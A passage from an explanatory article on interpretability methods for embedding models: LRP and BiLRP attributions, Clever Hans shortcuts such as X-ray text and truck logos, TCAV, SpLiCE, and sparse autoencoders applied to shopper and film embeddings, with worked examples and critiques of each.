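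With more than two clusters, the explanation also depends on which other clusters the case is compared with. If we add a cluster C with its centroid at (4, 4), the evidence for A against C is 6, all from input 1, because the case is equally far from both centroids on input 2. A strict minimum would use only the smaller total, the 5 from the comparison with B, and leave the shares at 2 and 3. NEON uses a soft minimum, −log Σ exp(−βh_k), which also counts other close clusters. With β = 1, the total is 4.69, of which 73% goes to the comparison with B and 27% to the comparison with C. If we divide each part between the inputs in the same proportions as above, input 1 gets 2.6 and input 2 gets 2.1. Input 1 is now the main reason, and this result depends on β even though β doesn't affect which cluster is nearest.

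Kauffmann and colleagues tried the method on handwritten digits, with one cluster per digit. For a "3", it highlighted two areas at the left edge that would turn the digit into an "8" if filled in. To measure accuracy, they replaced the most relevant pixels first and recorded how quickly the evidence fell. It fell faster than with two simple gradient methods, but more slowly than with two methods that need more computation and start from the nearest point on the boundary. The replacement pixels came from that same point, which gave those two methods an advantage. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) has since extended the rewriting to nearest-neighbour classifiers and support vector machines.

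### Back through the embedding

If k-means runs on an embedding, the same two layers sit on top of the network that computes it. The formula for h_k then divides the evidence among the embedding's coordinates, which have no agreed meaning, so the evidence has to travel further back. NEON uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015. LRP starts with the output and hands it down one layer at a time until it reaches the inputs. Each unit passes its relevance to the units below in proportion to what they contributed to it:

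R_j = Σ_k (a_j w_jk ÷ Σ_i a_i w_ik) R_k,

where a_j is the value of unit j, w_jk is the weight of its connection to unit k in the layer above, and R is relevance. Unless constants in the network absorb some of it, the total stays the same at every layer.

A small network with two inputs, both equal to 1, shows the steps. Hidden unit P adds the inputs and gets 2, hidden unit Q copies input 2 and gets 1, and the output is P − Q = 1. LRP gives P a relevance of 2 and Q a relevance of −1. P divides its 2 equally between the inputs, and Q passes its −1 to input 2. Input 1 ends up with a relevance of 1 and input 2 with 0. This is correct because input 2 cancels out of the output.

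In deep networks the basic rule gives noisy results, so researchers often use variants. One variant, the γ-rule, multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ before dividing the relevance. With γ = 1, P receives 4/3 and Q receives −1/3, and the inputs end up with 2/3 and 1/3. The total is still 1, but an input with no effect gets a third of the credit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists this as a known weakness of some LRP rules. It also reports that using different rules in different layers gives more faithful results in practice than any single rule.

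For text, a cluster assignment can be traced back to individual words. Kauffmann and colleagues clustered messages from internet newsgroups, representing each message by the average of its words' embeddings. Because averaging is linear, relevance can be passed directly to every coordinate of every word's embedding, and adding up the relevance across a word's coordinates gives the word one score. Two messages from different newsgroups were in the same cluster, and NEON highlighted "evidence" in both, along with related words such as "court" and "warrant". The clustering scored only 45% on the usual measure, which compares clusters with the original newsgroups, but the highlighted words suggest that at least some of the apparent errors were sensible groupings.

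### Dividing a similarity among pairs of inputs

Many systems compare embeddings without forming clusters, for example to find stored images that resemble a new one. A common measure of similarity is the dot product, which multiplies two embeddings coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) introduces BiLRP, a method that explains this similarity by dividing it among pairs of features, one from each image. It uses pairs because a feature in one image counts only if something in the other matches it.

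The method runs LRP separately for every coordinate of each embedding, then multiplies and adds:

R(i, i′) = Σ_m R_m(i) · R′_m(i′),

where R_m(i) is the share of feature i in coordinate m of one image, and R′_m(i′) is the share of feature i′ in the same coordinate of the other.

Suppose two X-rays have the embeddings (3, 1) and (3, 2), so their similarity is 9 + 2 = 11. In X-ray A, LRP traces (2, 0) to the printed text and (1, 1) to the lungs. In X-ray B, it traces (3, 0) to the text and (0, 2) to the lungs.

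| | Text in B | Lungs in B |
|---|---|---|
| **Text in A** | 6 | 0 |
| **Lungs in A** | 3 | 2 |

The four shares add up to 11, and more than half of the similarity comes from text matching text. Individual coordinates do not appear in the result. Under the basic rule, rotating both embeddings leaves every share unchanged, so BiLRP avoids the problem that makes coordinates useless as reasons. The shares add up exactly to the similarity for a common type of network without constant terms. For two images of 224 by 224 pixels, the table would have about 2.5 billion entries, one for each pair of pixels, so researchers add up the shares over patches and draw lines between the patches that matter most.

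Eberle and colleagues tested BiLRP on a task where they knew the right answer. They trained a network to count the matches between two sequences of six digits, which it did almost perfectly, and compared the explanations with the true matches. BiLRP's explanations were closer to the true matches than those of three simpler methods. Setting γ to 0.09 worked better than setting it to zero, which produced spurious negative shares.

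They then examined VGG-16, a widely used image classifier. In one pair of photographs, each showing a large animal, the similarity came mainly from a small white calf at the side of one picture. In another test, the model seemed good at recognising a footballer across video frames, but part of the match came from a stationary corner flag.

Explanations can also lead to testable predictions. For pairs of faces, BiLRP showed that VGG-16's top layer matched little more than the eyes or nose, while an earlier layer used more of the face. Eberle and colleagues suspected that the earlier layer would be better for identifying people. On a dataset of 605 people, classifiers built on the earlier layer were right 62% of the time, compared with 19% for those built on the top layer. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, a 2025 survey, reports that Vasileiou and Eberle applied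 BiLRP to models that compare texts in 2024.

### Covid-19 and the text on the X-rays

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unintended gestures. Machine-learning researchers use the name for models that are right for the wrong reasons. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect in models that learn embeddings without task-specific labels. A fault in an embedding can spread further than a fault in one classifier, because many later models may use the same embedding.

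Their medical case uses PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP (OpenAI's model for matching images with captions) further trained on radiology images. To imitate the early pandemic, when few X-rays of Covid-19 patients existed, they merged two collections. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) supplied 2,597 X-rays taken between 1992 and 2015, so all were negative. A public collection on GitHub supplied another 535, made up of 193 negatives and all 342 of the positives. They then trained a linear classifier on PubMedCLIP's embeddings to separate positive from negative X-rays.

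| Test images | Accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 88.6% | 14% |
| NIH only | 100% | 0% |
| GitHub only | 75.2% | 40% |

The accuracy for all images and for GitHub gives positive and negative cases equal weight. The classifier wrongly diagnosed Covid-19 in 40% of the GitHub patients who were healthy or had another illness, which the overall accuracy of 88.6% does not show. GitHub's images came from many sources, so they resemble real hospital conditions more closely. The test set had only 25 negative images from GitHub, so the 40% is ten images, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. Even so, the classifier made no mistakes on the 45 NIH images, and the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

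Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP to find out why PubMedCLIP treats two Covid-19 X-rays as similar, and found that the similarity came from text printed on both images. Such similarities directly affect the diagnosis, because the classifier's score can be written as a weighted sum of the new image's similarities to the training images. Applying LRP to the classifier itself also highlighted printed annotations. In positive images these counted as evidence for Covid-19, while annotations in the upper right corner counted against it.

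They attribute the false positives to the annotations on the images. NIH images made up 2,552 of the 2,720 negative training examples, and their annotations look much alike, so the classifier learned to associate those annotations with a negative result. Negative images from GitHub have different annotations and therefore lack that cue.

BiLRP needed neither the diagnoses nor a record of where each image came from. Comparing error rates between sources is simpler, but it requires that record. The explanation fits the errors, but Kauffmann and colleagues do not report erasing the text and rerunning the classifier, or repairing PubMedCLIP. They also found that the embeddings group images more by source than by diagnosis, so other differences between the sources, such as equipment or image processing, could also have contributed to the false positives.

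### Trucks, fish and factory defects

The evidence is stronger for ordinary photographs, because Kauffmann and colleagues changed those images. They trained classifiers to distinguish eight kinds of truck, using embeddings from the original CLIP and from two models that learn from images alone, SimCLR and BarlowTwins. For pairs of garbage truck images, BiLRP traced the similarity between CLIP embeddings partly to a logo in the lower left corner, while for SimCLR and BarlowTwins it highlighted the truck. Kauffmann and colleagues then added a similar logo to all 400 test images.

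| Model | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy with logo |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| CLIP after repair | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| BarlowTwins | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Ordinary classifier trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% |

CLIP lost 4.5 percentage points, and the other models lost almost nothing. On the images with a logo, 55% of CLIP's errors were other vehicles labeled as garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% for the other models. The logo had therefore helped CLIP score well on the original images. CLIP learns to match images with captions, and visible text helps with that task, which probably explains its sensitivity to the logo.

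To repair the model, Kauffmann and colleagues removed the feature maps in an early layer that responded most strongly to text. Removing five gave the figures in the table. Removing 20 reduced accuracy to 81.2% with or without the logo, so the model became insensitive to the logo but also lost useful information. Because they repaired the embedding itself, later classifiers built on it could benefit without separate corrections.

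A test on 16 kinds of fish gave a less clear result. BiLRP showed that all three models concentrated on people holding the fish. On a rebalanced set of pictures with people, BarlowTwins fell from 83.1% to 75.6% and SimCLR from 82.2% to 78.6%. But SimCLR scored a similar 78.4% on pictures without people, so its drop is hard to attribute to people alone.

The factory test uses D2Neighbors, a simple model for detecting defective products. It compares a photograph with photographs of good products and flags it if even the nearest ones are far away. Like NEON's second layer, D2Neighbors takes a soft minimum of distances, so LRP can trace its score back to pixels. On five types of product, including bottles, pills and wood, it missed 4% of defects. Kauffmann and colleagues then switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths the transitions between pixels. The share of missed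 defects rose to 26%, even though the image quality had improved.

The pixel heat maps had only partly revealed the problem, because most of the relevance lay on the real defects, with some scattered over the background. The researchers then added a step that converts the image into patterns of different fineness and back again. This leaves the model's output unchanged but lets LRP assign relevance to each level of fineness. Much of the background relevance came from very fine patterns that smoothing removes, such as the grain of the wood. The researchers fixed this by blurring all images before training and use. The F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, had fallen from 0.92 to 0.80 with the new shrinking method. With blurring, it was 0.94 under the old method and 0.93 under the new one.

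In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach of finding and correcting such faults to four medical datasets. They report reducing the reliance on data artefacts in both older image networks and newer transformer models.

### Does the heat map depend on the model?

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) used 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs to test whether a heat map that highlights printed text shows that the model uses the text. They trained some models on data in which 80% of the dogs but only 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. They trained others on data in which the watermark was equally common on both animals or absent. The first group's AUC fell from 0.92 on similar data to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the animal, which shows that these models had learned to use it.

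If attribution reflects what a model has learned, the watermark should receive much more importance in models that use it than in models that don't. Clark and colleagues found almost no difference for any of five methods, including two versions of LRP. In all the models, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present, even in models trained without watermarks. For one version of LRP, the presence of the watermark explained 67% of the variation in importance, while whether it had been a useful clue or an irrelevant mark during training explained 3%. The heat maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the model at all.

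Encoding dark pixels as high numbers instead of low ones made no real difference to the models' accuracy. But this version of LRP now assigned less importance to the watermarked area than to the same area without a watermark, so the explanation depended partly on how the image was stored.

Clark and colleagues tested only one type of image network, used the methods' default settings, and did not test BiLRP. They also discarded the sign of each attribution, so evidence for and against a class counted the same. Still, printed text on an X-ray is bright and sharp-edged, like a watermark, so a heat map that highlights it is weak evidence on its own that the model relies on it. The truck experiment, which has no equivalent in the X-ray case, is much more convincing because all the models saw the same logo, but BiLRP highlighted it only for CLIP, and adding it harmed only CLIP.

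*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study of defect detectors, has a related problem. It calculates a "Clever Hans score" by subtracting the agreement between the heat map and the marked defect from the model's detection accuracy. For toothbrushes, one detector had an accuracy of 96% but a Clever Hans score of 76, so the agreement was only about 20%. The whole gap counts against the model, though a poor heat map would produce the same gap.

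### Choosing and testing the rules

LRP is a family of rules, and *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) argues that users should justify the rule they choose for each layer. The choice can matter considerably. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) compared rules on 200 photographs by keeping only the most relevant 10% of pixels and blurring the rest. The classifier kept its original answer for 41% of the photographs under one rule and 47% under another. A small change in how the second rule scales its numbers raised its figure to 53%. Under a further rule, the positive and negative shares largely cancelled out, and their combined size, ignoring sign, was typically 21 times the output they were supposed to explain.

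One solution is to pick the rules that do best in such a test. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) did this for three models that take gene activity as input. It masked the genes that each method ranked highest and measured the effect on the model. LRP was the most faithful method for all three models. This is encouraging for named inputs, since a biologist can look up a gene. But the paper also used the same kind of test to choose LRP's rules for each model, which favors a method with many settings.

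The result also depends on the test. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proves that three ways of measuring faithfulness need not rank explanations in the same order. Clark and colleagues object more fundamentally that masking tests give a method credit for highlighting anything the model uses, including features that carry no information about the answer. For example, a model may use a watermark only to subtract it from the picture behind it, and removing its watermark detector could then make the model perform worse.

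Whether that objection matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. A doctor looking for signs of disease could be misled by a feature that the model uses only as a correction, but a refused borrower who wants to know what affected the score has a legitimate interest in such features too.

### From highlighted pixels to a reason

Even a faithful heat map of an X-ray shows only where the relevant pixels are, not what they have in common. A highlighted patch containing the word "PORTABLE" could matter because of the letters, their brightness or their position in the corner. Kauffmann and colleagues named the feature "text" by looking at examples. In the factory photographs, the fault became clear only when they described the images by how fine their patterns were, rather than by their pixels.

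Models whose inputs are words, genes or industrial sectors are easier to explain, because each input already has a name. But the explanation may still be long. In a transaction history, relevance may be spread over hundreds of payments, and the fact that matters, such as income that has become irregular, may not appear in any single payment.

Changing the input can settle some of these questions. If replacing the letters with equally bright shapes doesn't change the diagnosis, the diagnosis didn't depend on which letters they were. If moving the text to another corner does change it, the text's position matters. The heat map helps researchers choose which of the many possible changes to try first.

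## Naming the directions inside an embedding: shoppers and film viewers

Researchers can name directions inside the embedding instead of highlighting parts of the input. Directions defined by the data keep their meaning when the embedding is rotated, unlike single coordinates. If a few named directions add up to most of a customer's embedding, an analyst can replace 256 unlabeled numbers with a description such as "0.7 dog lover, 0.3 new parent".

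### Names chosen in advance

One way to name a direction is to choose a concept first and then find the direction that represents it. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) for this. The user collects examples that show the concept and examples that don't, runs them through the trained model, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of embeddings. The concept vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the examples that show the concept.

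The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) takes the case of a model that recognises doctors in photographs and asks whether the concept "woman" matters to its "doctor" score. For each photograph, TCAV measures how the score s changes when the embedding z moves slightly along v:

S = ∇s(z) · v,

where ∇s(z) is the gradient of the score. If the gradient is (1, −0.5) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then S = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so a small step towards "woman" raises the score. The TCAV score is the share of doctor photographs for which S is positive. To guard against chance, the user repeats the procedure with vectors trained on random sets of images, which should have no consistent effect.

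TCAV therefore tests whether the output is sensitive to a concept, which most naming methods don't do. But it counts only the sign of S, so a tiny positive effect on every photograph gives a score of 100%. If the model computes its output as a weighted sum of the embedding, the gradient is the same for every photograph, and the TCAV score can only be 0% or 100%. TCAV also tests only the concepts that someone thought of. If the model relies on hospital corridors, a test of "woman" and "white coat" won't reveal it. If most of the women in the example photographs are standing in corridors, the test will attribute the effect of the corridors to "woman".

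SpLiCE, which Bhalla and colleagues introduced in 2024, starts from a whole vocabulary. It works on CLIP, which gives images and words embeddings in the same space, so every word already has a direction. SpLiCE looks for a few words whose embeddings t_j add up to the image's embedding z:

minimise ‖z − Σ_j a_j t_j‖² + λ Σ_j a_j, with every weight a_j at least 0.

The first term measures how badly the words reproduce the image's embedding. The second penalizes the weights on the words, which makes most of them exactly zero. This tests which words describe the embedding, but not whether a later classifier uses them.

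A gap in the vocabulary can produce a false description. Suppose the embedding of "dog" is (1, 0), that of "snow" is (0, 1), and that of "husky" is (0.8, 0.6), but the vocabulary lacks "husky". With a negligible penalty, SpLiCE describes a photograph of a husky on a sofa as 0.8 dog and 0.6 snow. Because the sum is exact, the reader can't tell from it that the picture contains no snow. If the vocabulary also lacks "snow", the description is 0.8 dog, with an unexplained remainder of length 0.6. This is better because the reader can see that something is missing.

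Neither method has an obvious starting point for purchase histories, because the embeddings don't share a space with words and nobody has a complete list of the habits that distinguish shoppers. *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, therefore finds the directions first and names them afterwards.

### A purchase history as a weighted sum

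Their argument starts from a simple model of shopping with a fixed set of behaviour types, each with its own typical purchases. Every user is a mixture of a few types. If a user is 0.7 dog lover and 0.3 new parent, each purchase has a 70% chance of being typical of dog lovers and a 30% chance of being typical of new parents.

Suppose that each product has an embedding and that the user's embedding is the average over everything the user bought. If dog lovers' purchases average (1, 0) and new parents' purchases average (0.6, 0.8), the expected embedding of this user is

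0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.88, 0.24).

In general, u ≈ Σ_k w_k d_k, where u is the user's embedding, w_k is the weight of type k and d_k is the average embedding of that type's purchases. The equation is approximate because a real user's ten orders may include six or eight for the dog instead of seven.

The directions d_k usually overlap. Related types, such as "coffee connoisseur" and "home barista", have similar directions because they buy similar things, and if there are more types than coordinates, even the directions for unrelated types have to overlap. Researchers call this superposition. It explains why a single coordinate rarely has a meaning of its own. For example, the first coordinate above is high for dog lovers and also fairly high for new parents.

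Many recommendation systems use a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, and the numbers it computes for one purchase depend on the other purchases in the history. If the system averages those numbers over the whole history, the weighted sum may still hold approximately. If it uses only the embedding from the last position, as Nubank's credit model does, the argument doesn't apply directly. Kozaczuk and colleagues conjecture that similar structure appears there, but they don't test this.

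### Finding the types and naming them

An analyst with only the embeddings knows neither the weights nor the directions. A sparse autoencoder learns both by trying to rebuild every user's embedding from a few directions. Its first half turns the embedding into a list of non-negative weights ŵ, and its second half multiplies each weight by a learned direction of length 1 and adds up the results to get û. Training minimises

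L(u) = ‖u − û‖² + λ Σ_j ŵ_j.

A larger λ gives shorter descriptions but a less accurate û. SpLiCE has the same trade-off, but here the directions are learned.

If the learned directions include (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), weights of 0.7 and 0.3 rebuild (0.88, 0.24) exactly. But if there is also a "toy collector" direction at (0.8, 0.6), then 0.56 dog lover plus 0.40 toy collector gives (0.88, 0.24) too. These weights add up to 0.96 instead of 1, so the loss is lower and training would push the autoencoder toward the wrong description. Such coincidences are unavoidable with only two coordinates and become rarer as the number of coordinates grows, but an exact reconstruction never proves that the weights are right.

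A language model then names each direction. For the shopping data, Kozaczuk and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the purchase summaries of ten users with high weights on the direction and ten random users, and asked for the pattern that only the first group showed. The model returned a short name such as "Premium_Dog_Food_Buyers", a one-sentence description and a confidence score. They instructed it not to make claims about brands or prices, because these embeddings contain only the categories that people bought and roughly how often. They excluded names with a confidence score below 0.6 from later searches.

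### Seventy-five known types

Testing whether the method recovers the right types requires users whose types are known. Kozaczuk and colleagues defined 75 types, created 100,000 synthetic users with two to six types each, and had a language model write a purchase history for each user. The median history had about 55 orders, of which 5% to 20% were unrelated to the user's types.

They then trained a transformer to recommend products from these histories and averaged its output into an embedding of 256 numbers per user. They compared the sparse autoencoder with versions of two older methods. Independent component analysis (ICA) finds directions in the embedding that are as statistically independent of each other as possible, and it can't find more directions than the embedding has coordinates. The k-means version measures how similar a user is to each cluster's centroid and keeps only the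 strongest similarities, so one user can belong to several clusters.

| Method | Types recovered | Agreement with true weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 97% (73 of 75) | 0.58 |
| ICA | 59% | 0.53 |
| K-means | 52% | 0.45 |
| Best linear method that knows the true weights | | 0.78 |

A type counts as recovered if some learned direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the true one, an angle of at most about 45 degrees. This criterion is loose, although two random directions in 256 dimensions would be almost at right angles.

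Agreement is the average cosine similarity between a user's recovered weights and true weights. For a user who is 0.7 dog lover and 0.3 new parent, answering only "dog lover" would score 0.92, and answering only "new parent" would score 0.39. Most of the synthetic users had more than two types, which makes high scores harder to reach, but 0.58 still implies many wrong or badly weighted types. The ceiling of 0.78 shows that no linear method can recover all the information. The autoencoder is therefore much better at finding which types exist in a population than at estimating how much of each type one customer is, which is needed to explain a decision about that customer.

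The older methods did better in some comparisons. Kozaczuk and colleagues also tested simpler embeddings, made by averaging product embeddings and compressing the result to between 16 and 128 numbers. ICA agreed better with the true weights than the newer method did at 48 numbers or more, and k-means did as well as the newer method or slightly better at 24 or fewer. ICA's individual directions also tracked single types more closely, perhaps because the synthetic users' types were chosen almost independently, as ICA assumes. All these users were built as mixtures of types, so the test shows what the method can recover if real people are such mixtures, but it doesn't test whether they are.

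### Real shoppers and film viewers

Nobody knows the true types of real people, so Kozaczuk and colleagues tested whether they could use the names to find the right users. Given a request such as "gardeners", a language model rated how relevant each named direction was, and the system ranked users by their weights on the relevant ones. They measured success by lift. If 226 users are new parents, lift is the number of new parents among the 226 top-ranked users, divided by the number expected among 226 users chosen at random.

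The shopping data covered 1.8 million purchases by 5,027 people in the United States. Six tests used purchases before 2021 to find people who later bought, for example, pet or baby products. The aim of two more was to find people who reported in a survey that they had become parents or moved house in 2021. The film data came from MovieLens, a site where people rate films. It covered 6,040 viewers and 32 requests, such as "fans of Alfred Hitchcock films". A fan was anyone who had watched at least three films on a fixed list. Two transformers, SASRec and BERT4Rec, produced the film embeddings.

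| Test | Sparse autoencoder | K-means | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later purchases | 1.93 | 1.85 | 1.86 |
| Life events | 5.30 | 4.29 | 4.75 |
| Films, SASRec | 2.53 | 2.16 | 1.99 |
| Films, BERT4Rec | 2.38 | 2.41 | 2.08 |

The autoencoder performed best on both groups of shopping tests, clearly on life events and narrowly on later purchases. But its AUC on life events was about the same as ICA's (0.715 against 0.713), and ICA gave a score to more of the right people in both groups. On films, the autoencoder and k-means did not differ statistically significantly in lift or AUC for either transformer. A much simpler method, which compared the request with the titles a viewer had watched, had a slightly higher AUC than both but a much lower lift.

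For films, the autoencoder's advantages over k-means were coverage and variety. It gave a score to 98% of the fans, compared with 81% to 85% for k-means. When Kozaczuk and colleagues looked for the five directions that best described the audience of *Jurassic Park*, all five k-means directions were kinds of comedy, while the autoencoder's covered science fiction, action, thrillers, sequels and comedy.

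Part of the autoencoder's advantage over ICA also depended on which model named the directions. When Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, named the shopping directions instead, the autoencoder's lead in lift on life events shrank from 0.32 to about 0.03. Llama gave nearly every name a confidence of about 0.92, so its scores were useless for filtering the names.

### Would random directions do as well?

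Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, question whether good names and accurate reconstructions show that an autoencoder has found anything real. They trained autoencoders on the internal embeddings of language models and compared them with versions in which the directions, or the patterns that activate them, stayed random. In the most successful of these versions, each direction started at random and could move only slightly, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point.

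This version almost matched the full autoencoder. In one test, a language model described each direction, and a second model used the description to predict which texts would activate that direction. The near-random directions scored 0.87 and the trained ones 0.90. In another test, the researchers edited a fact inside the model, such as which country Paris is in, without disturbing other facts. The near-random directions scored 0.73 and the trained ones 0.72.

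One reason is that there are so many directions that some will line up with almost any concept by chance. One of their autoencoders had 73,728, which is 32 times the number of coordinates. The term "near-random" is also a little misleading, because a cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature that was originally at right angles to it. When the directions were completely fixed, the editing score fell to around 0.6 and, in one comparison, the share of variance reproduced fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

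In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues hid 3,200 artificial features in 100 coordinates, so they knew which features an autoencoder should find. Some were common, but most were rare. Three of the four autoencoder designs reproduced about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and nearly all of those were among the most common. For customer embeddings, this suggests that autoencoders are most likely to miss unusual habits, even though such a habit may be what distinguishes one customer from others.

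Kozaczuk and colleagues reply by testing the same near-random baseline on their synthetic shoppers. It performed about as well as the full autoencoder only when the embedding was so small that there were many times more directions than coordinates. Their autoencoders for real data have only four directions per coordinate, so they did not run the baseline there. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because it leaves the names on the real data without a random control. That control would be well worth running, since near-random directions can also receive convincing names.

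Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raise a theoretical objection in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. They prove that an autoencoder generally can't recover the true features exactly unless these are extremely sparse, meaning that two are hardly ever active at once. In one of their examples, three features have strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the second and third point in opposite directions. These two largely cancel out, so the embedding is (0.5, 0.2). An autoencoder with the correct directions then returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which makes the strongest feature look weaker than the first and misses the third entirely.

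Anyone who is both a dog lover and a new parent violates the condition for exact recovery. Shopping habits probably cancel out less than in this example, but the Amazon test had a similar result. Nearly all the directions were recovered, but the individual weights were often wrong. Cui and colleagues suggest reducing the problem by giving less weight in the loss to coordinates that mix more features.

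### Split features, missing variance and misleading names

An autoencoder with room for many directions may replace "dog lover" with "large-dog owner" and "small-dog owner". This can lower the penalty, because each user then needs less total weight, but it makes one strong influence look like several weak ones in an explanation. Kozaczuk and colleagues merged directions that pointed in similar ways. On the averaged product embeddings with 128 numbers, merging raised the typical correlation between a direction and its best-matching type from about 0.35 to 0.70. On the transformer embeddings, it raised the correlation from 0.28 to 0.54 but lowered the agreement with users' true weights from 0.58 to 0.54.

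The directions also leave part of the embedding unexplained, and shorter descriptions leave out more. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on a film recommender by replacing its internal embeddings with the autoencoder's reconstructions and checking how often the next film a person watched was among the top ten recommendations.

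| Average number of directions in use | Variance explained | Next film in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original embedding | | 17.4% |
| 102 | 96% | 17.2% |
| 29 | 85% | 16.8% |
| 9 | 68% | 15.6% |
| 3 | 34% | 11.2% |

A description with three names is easy to read, but a recommender that uses only that description performs much worse than the original. With 102 directions, it performs almost as well as the original, but that is too many reasons for anyone to read. Kozaczuk and colleagues' film autoencoder has the same problem, with about 80 active directions per viewer. The table also shows that unexplained variance is a poor guide to how much the output changes. Losing 32% of the variance reduced the hit rate by only about a tenth, but losing much less could change another output more.

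Names can be wrong even when the directions are useful. A language model that sees ten users with high weights will usually find something they share, whether or not the direction responds to it. Some of the film directions in the Amazon study were named after tastes but tracked how many films a person watched. Kozaczuk and colleagues found them by comparing each direction's top users with equally heavy viewers who had no weight on it. If no genre or period was more common among the top users, they renamed the direction "heavy-watcher engagement axis". This is a good check, but it only catches names that mistake heavy viewing for a taste, and they ran it because they already suspected that mistake.

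Klenitskiy and colleagues made a more general check by comparing each direction with the known genres of the films that activated it. The direction that best matched horror had a correlation of 0.71 with that genre, but the best match for crime had only 0.29, so calling it "crime" would describe a small part of what it does. Other directions were narrower than any genre. One responded to the *Star Wars* series, and another almost exclusively to *Episode IV*.

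### Does the decision use the direction?

Even a perfect name shows only what the embedding contains. Suppose a system scores users for a camping advertisement with the weights (1, −2). For the user at (0.88, 0.24), the score is 0.88 − 0.48 = 0.4. It can be rewritten in terms of the named directions:

score = Σ_j ŵ_j (v · d_j) + v · (u − û),

where v now stands for the scoring weights and the last term is the contribution of the unexplained remainder. The dog lover direction contributes 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, the new parent direction contributes 0.3 × (−1) = −0.3, and here nothing remains. If the scoring weights were (0.8, −0.6) instead, the new parent direction would contribute exactly zero. The user would still be a new parent and the name would still be correct, but it would be no reason for the score.

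A deeper model has no such formula, so researchers change the direction and rerun the model. The resulting score depends on how they remove the direction. In the camping example, subtracting the 0.3 new parent leaves (0.7, 0) and a score of 0.7, which is the score without the autoencoder's "new parent" weight. Erasing the new parent direction removes everything a later step could use along it, including part of the dog lover, because the two directions overlap. The score then becomes 1.12.

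Klenitskiy and colleagues changed the values of directions in their film recommender. For one user, whose recommendations were all science fiction, setting the science fiction direction to zero removed some of these films, and setting it to −2 removed them all. For another user, whose list consisted mainly of action films and thrillers, a value of 5 filled the list with science fiction. Across all users, the share of each of the five genres tested rose steadily with the value of its direction, which is strong evidence that the recommender uses these directions.

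Setting the direction to zero is the most relevant test for explaining a particular list. The autoencoder's weights are never negative and almost never reach 5 in the data, so extreme settings show what the direction could do rather than what it did for this user. Extreme settings also damage the recommendations. Accuracy mostly fell by less than 10% between −2 and 2, but could fall sharply above 5 or below −5. Adjusting one genre also affected related genres; raising "fantasy", for example, brought in more adventure films.

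The same study shows that a direction can match a named genre more closely without having a larger effect on recommendations. Klenitskiy and colleagues trained linear classifiers to find directions for known genres. These directions had an average correlation of 0.70 with the genres, compared with 0.44 for the autoencoder's directions. Yet moving the embedding along either kind of direction changed the recommendations by similar amounts for science fiction, action and fantasy.

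A random control is useful here too, because almost any disturbance changes a recommendation list. *Opening the Black Box* (Ahmadov and Mansoury, 2025) looked for directions that make a recommender favour popular films. It replaced the films in real histories with random popular ones or random unpopular ones and noted which directions responded differently. Switching off the directions linked to popular films spread recommendations more evenly across films, while switching off those linked to unpopular films had the opposite effect.

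They then adjusted each direction in proportion to the strength of its link with popularity and compared the result with adding random noise. Adjusting all 4,096 directions raised the share of little-watched films in the recommendations from 49% to 62%, compared with 55% for noise. Adjusting only the 1,024 most strongly linked directions did worse than noise, at 51% compared with 53%. On a music dataset, the adjustments did better than noise at every setting.

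Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026), in *From Knots to Knobs*, place an autoencoder permanently inside a recommender so that users or editors can strengthen a direction such as "love stories". They warn that some recommenders tolerate the insertion less well than others. If a system computes its output from the autoencoder's reconstruction, whatever the reconstruction leaves out no longer affects the output, though a direction's name can still be wrong.

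Kozaczuk and colleagues point out that a company could find and remove directions for sensitive traits, but they don't test this on a recommender. Their searches show that the embeddings contain information about, for example, who has recently become a parent. They acknowledge that naming the directions makes such facts easier to find for anyone who has the embeddings. It is still unclear whether the recommender uses this information, and whether a named direction could legally count as a reason for denying credit.

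### A named variable from an Alzheimer's model

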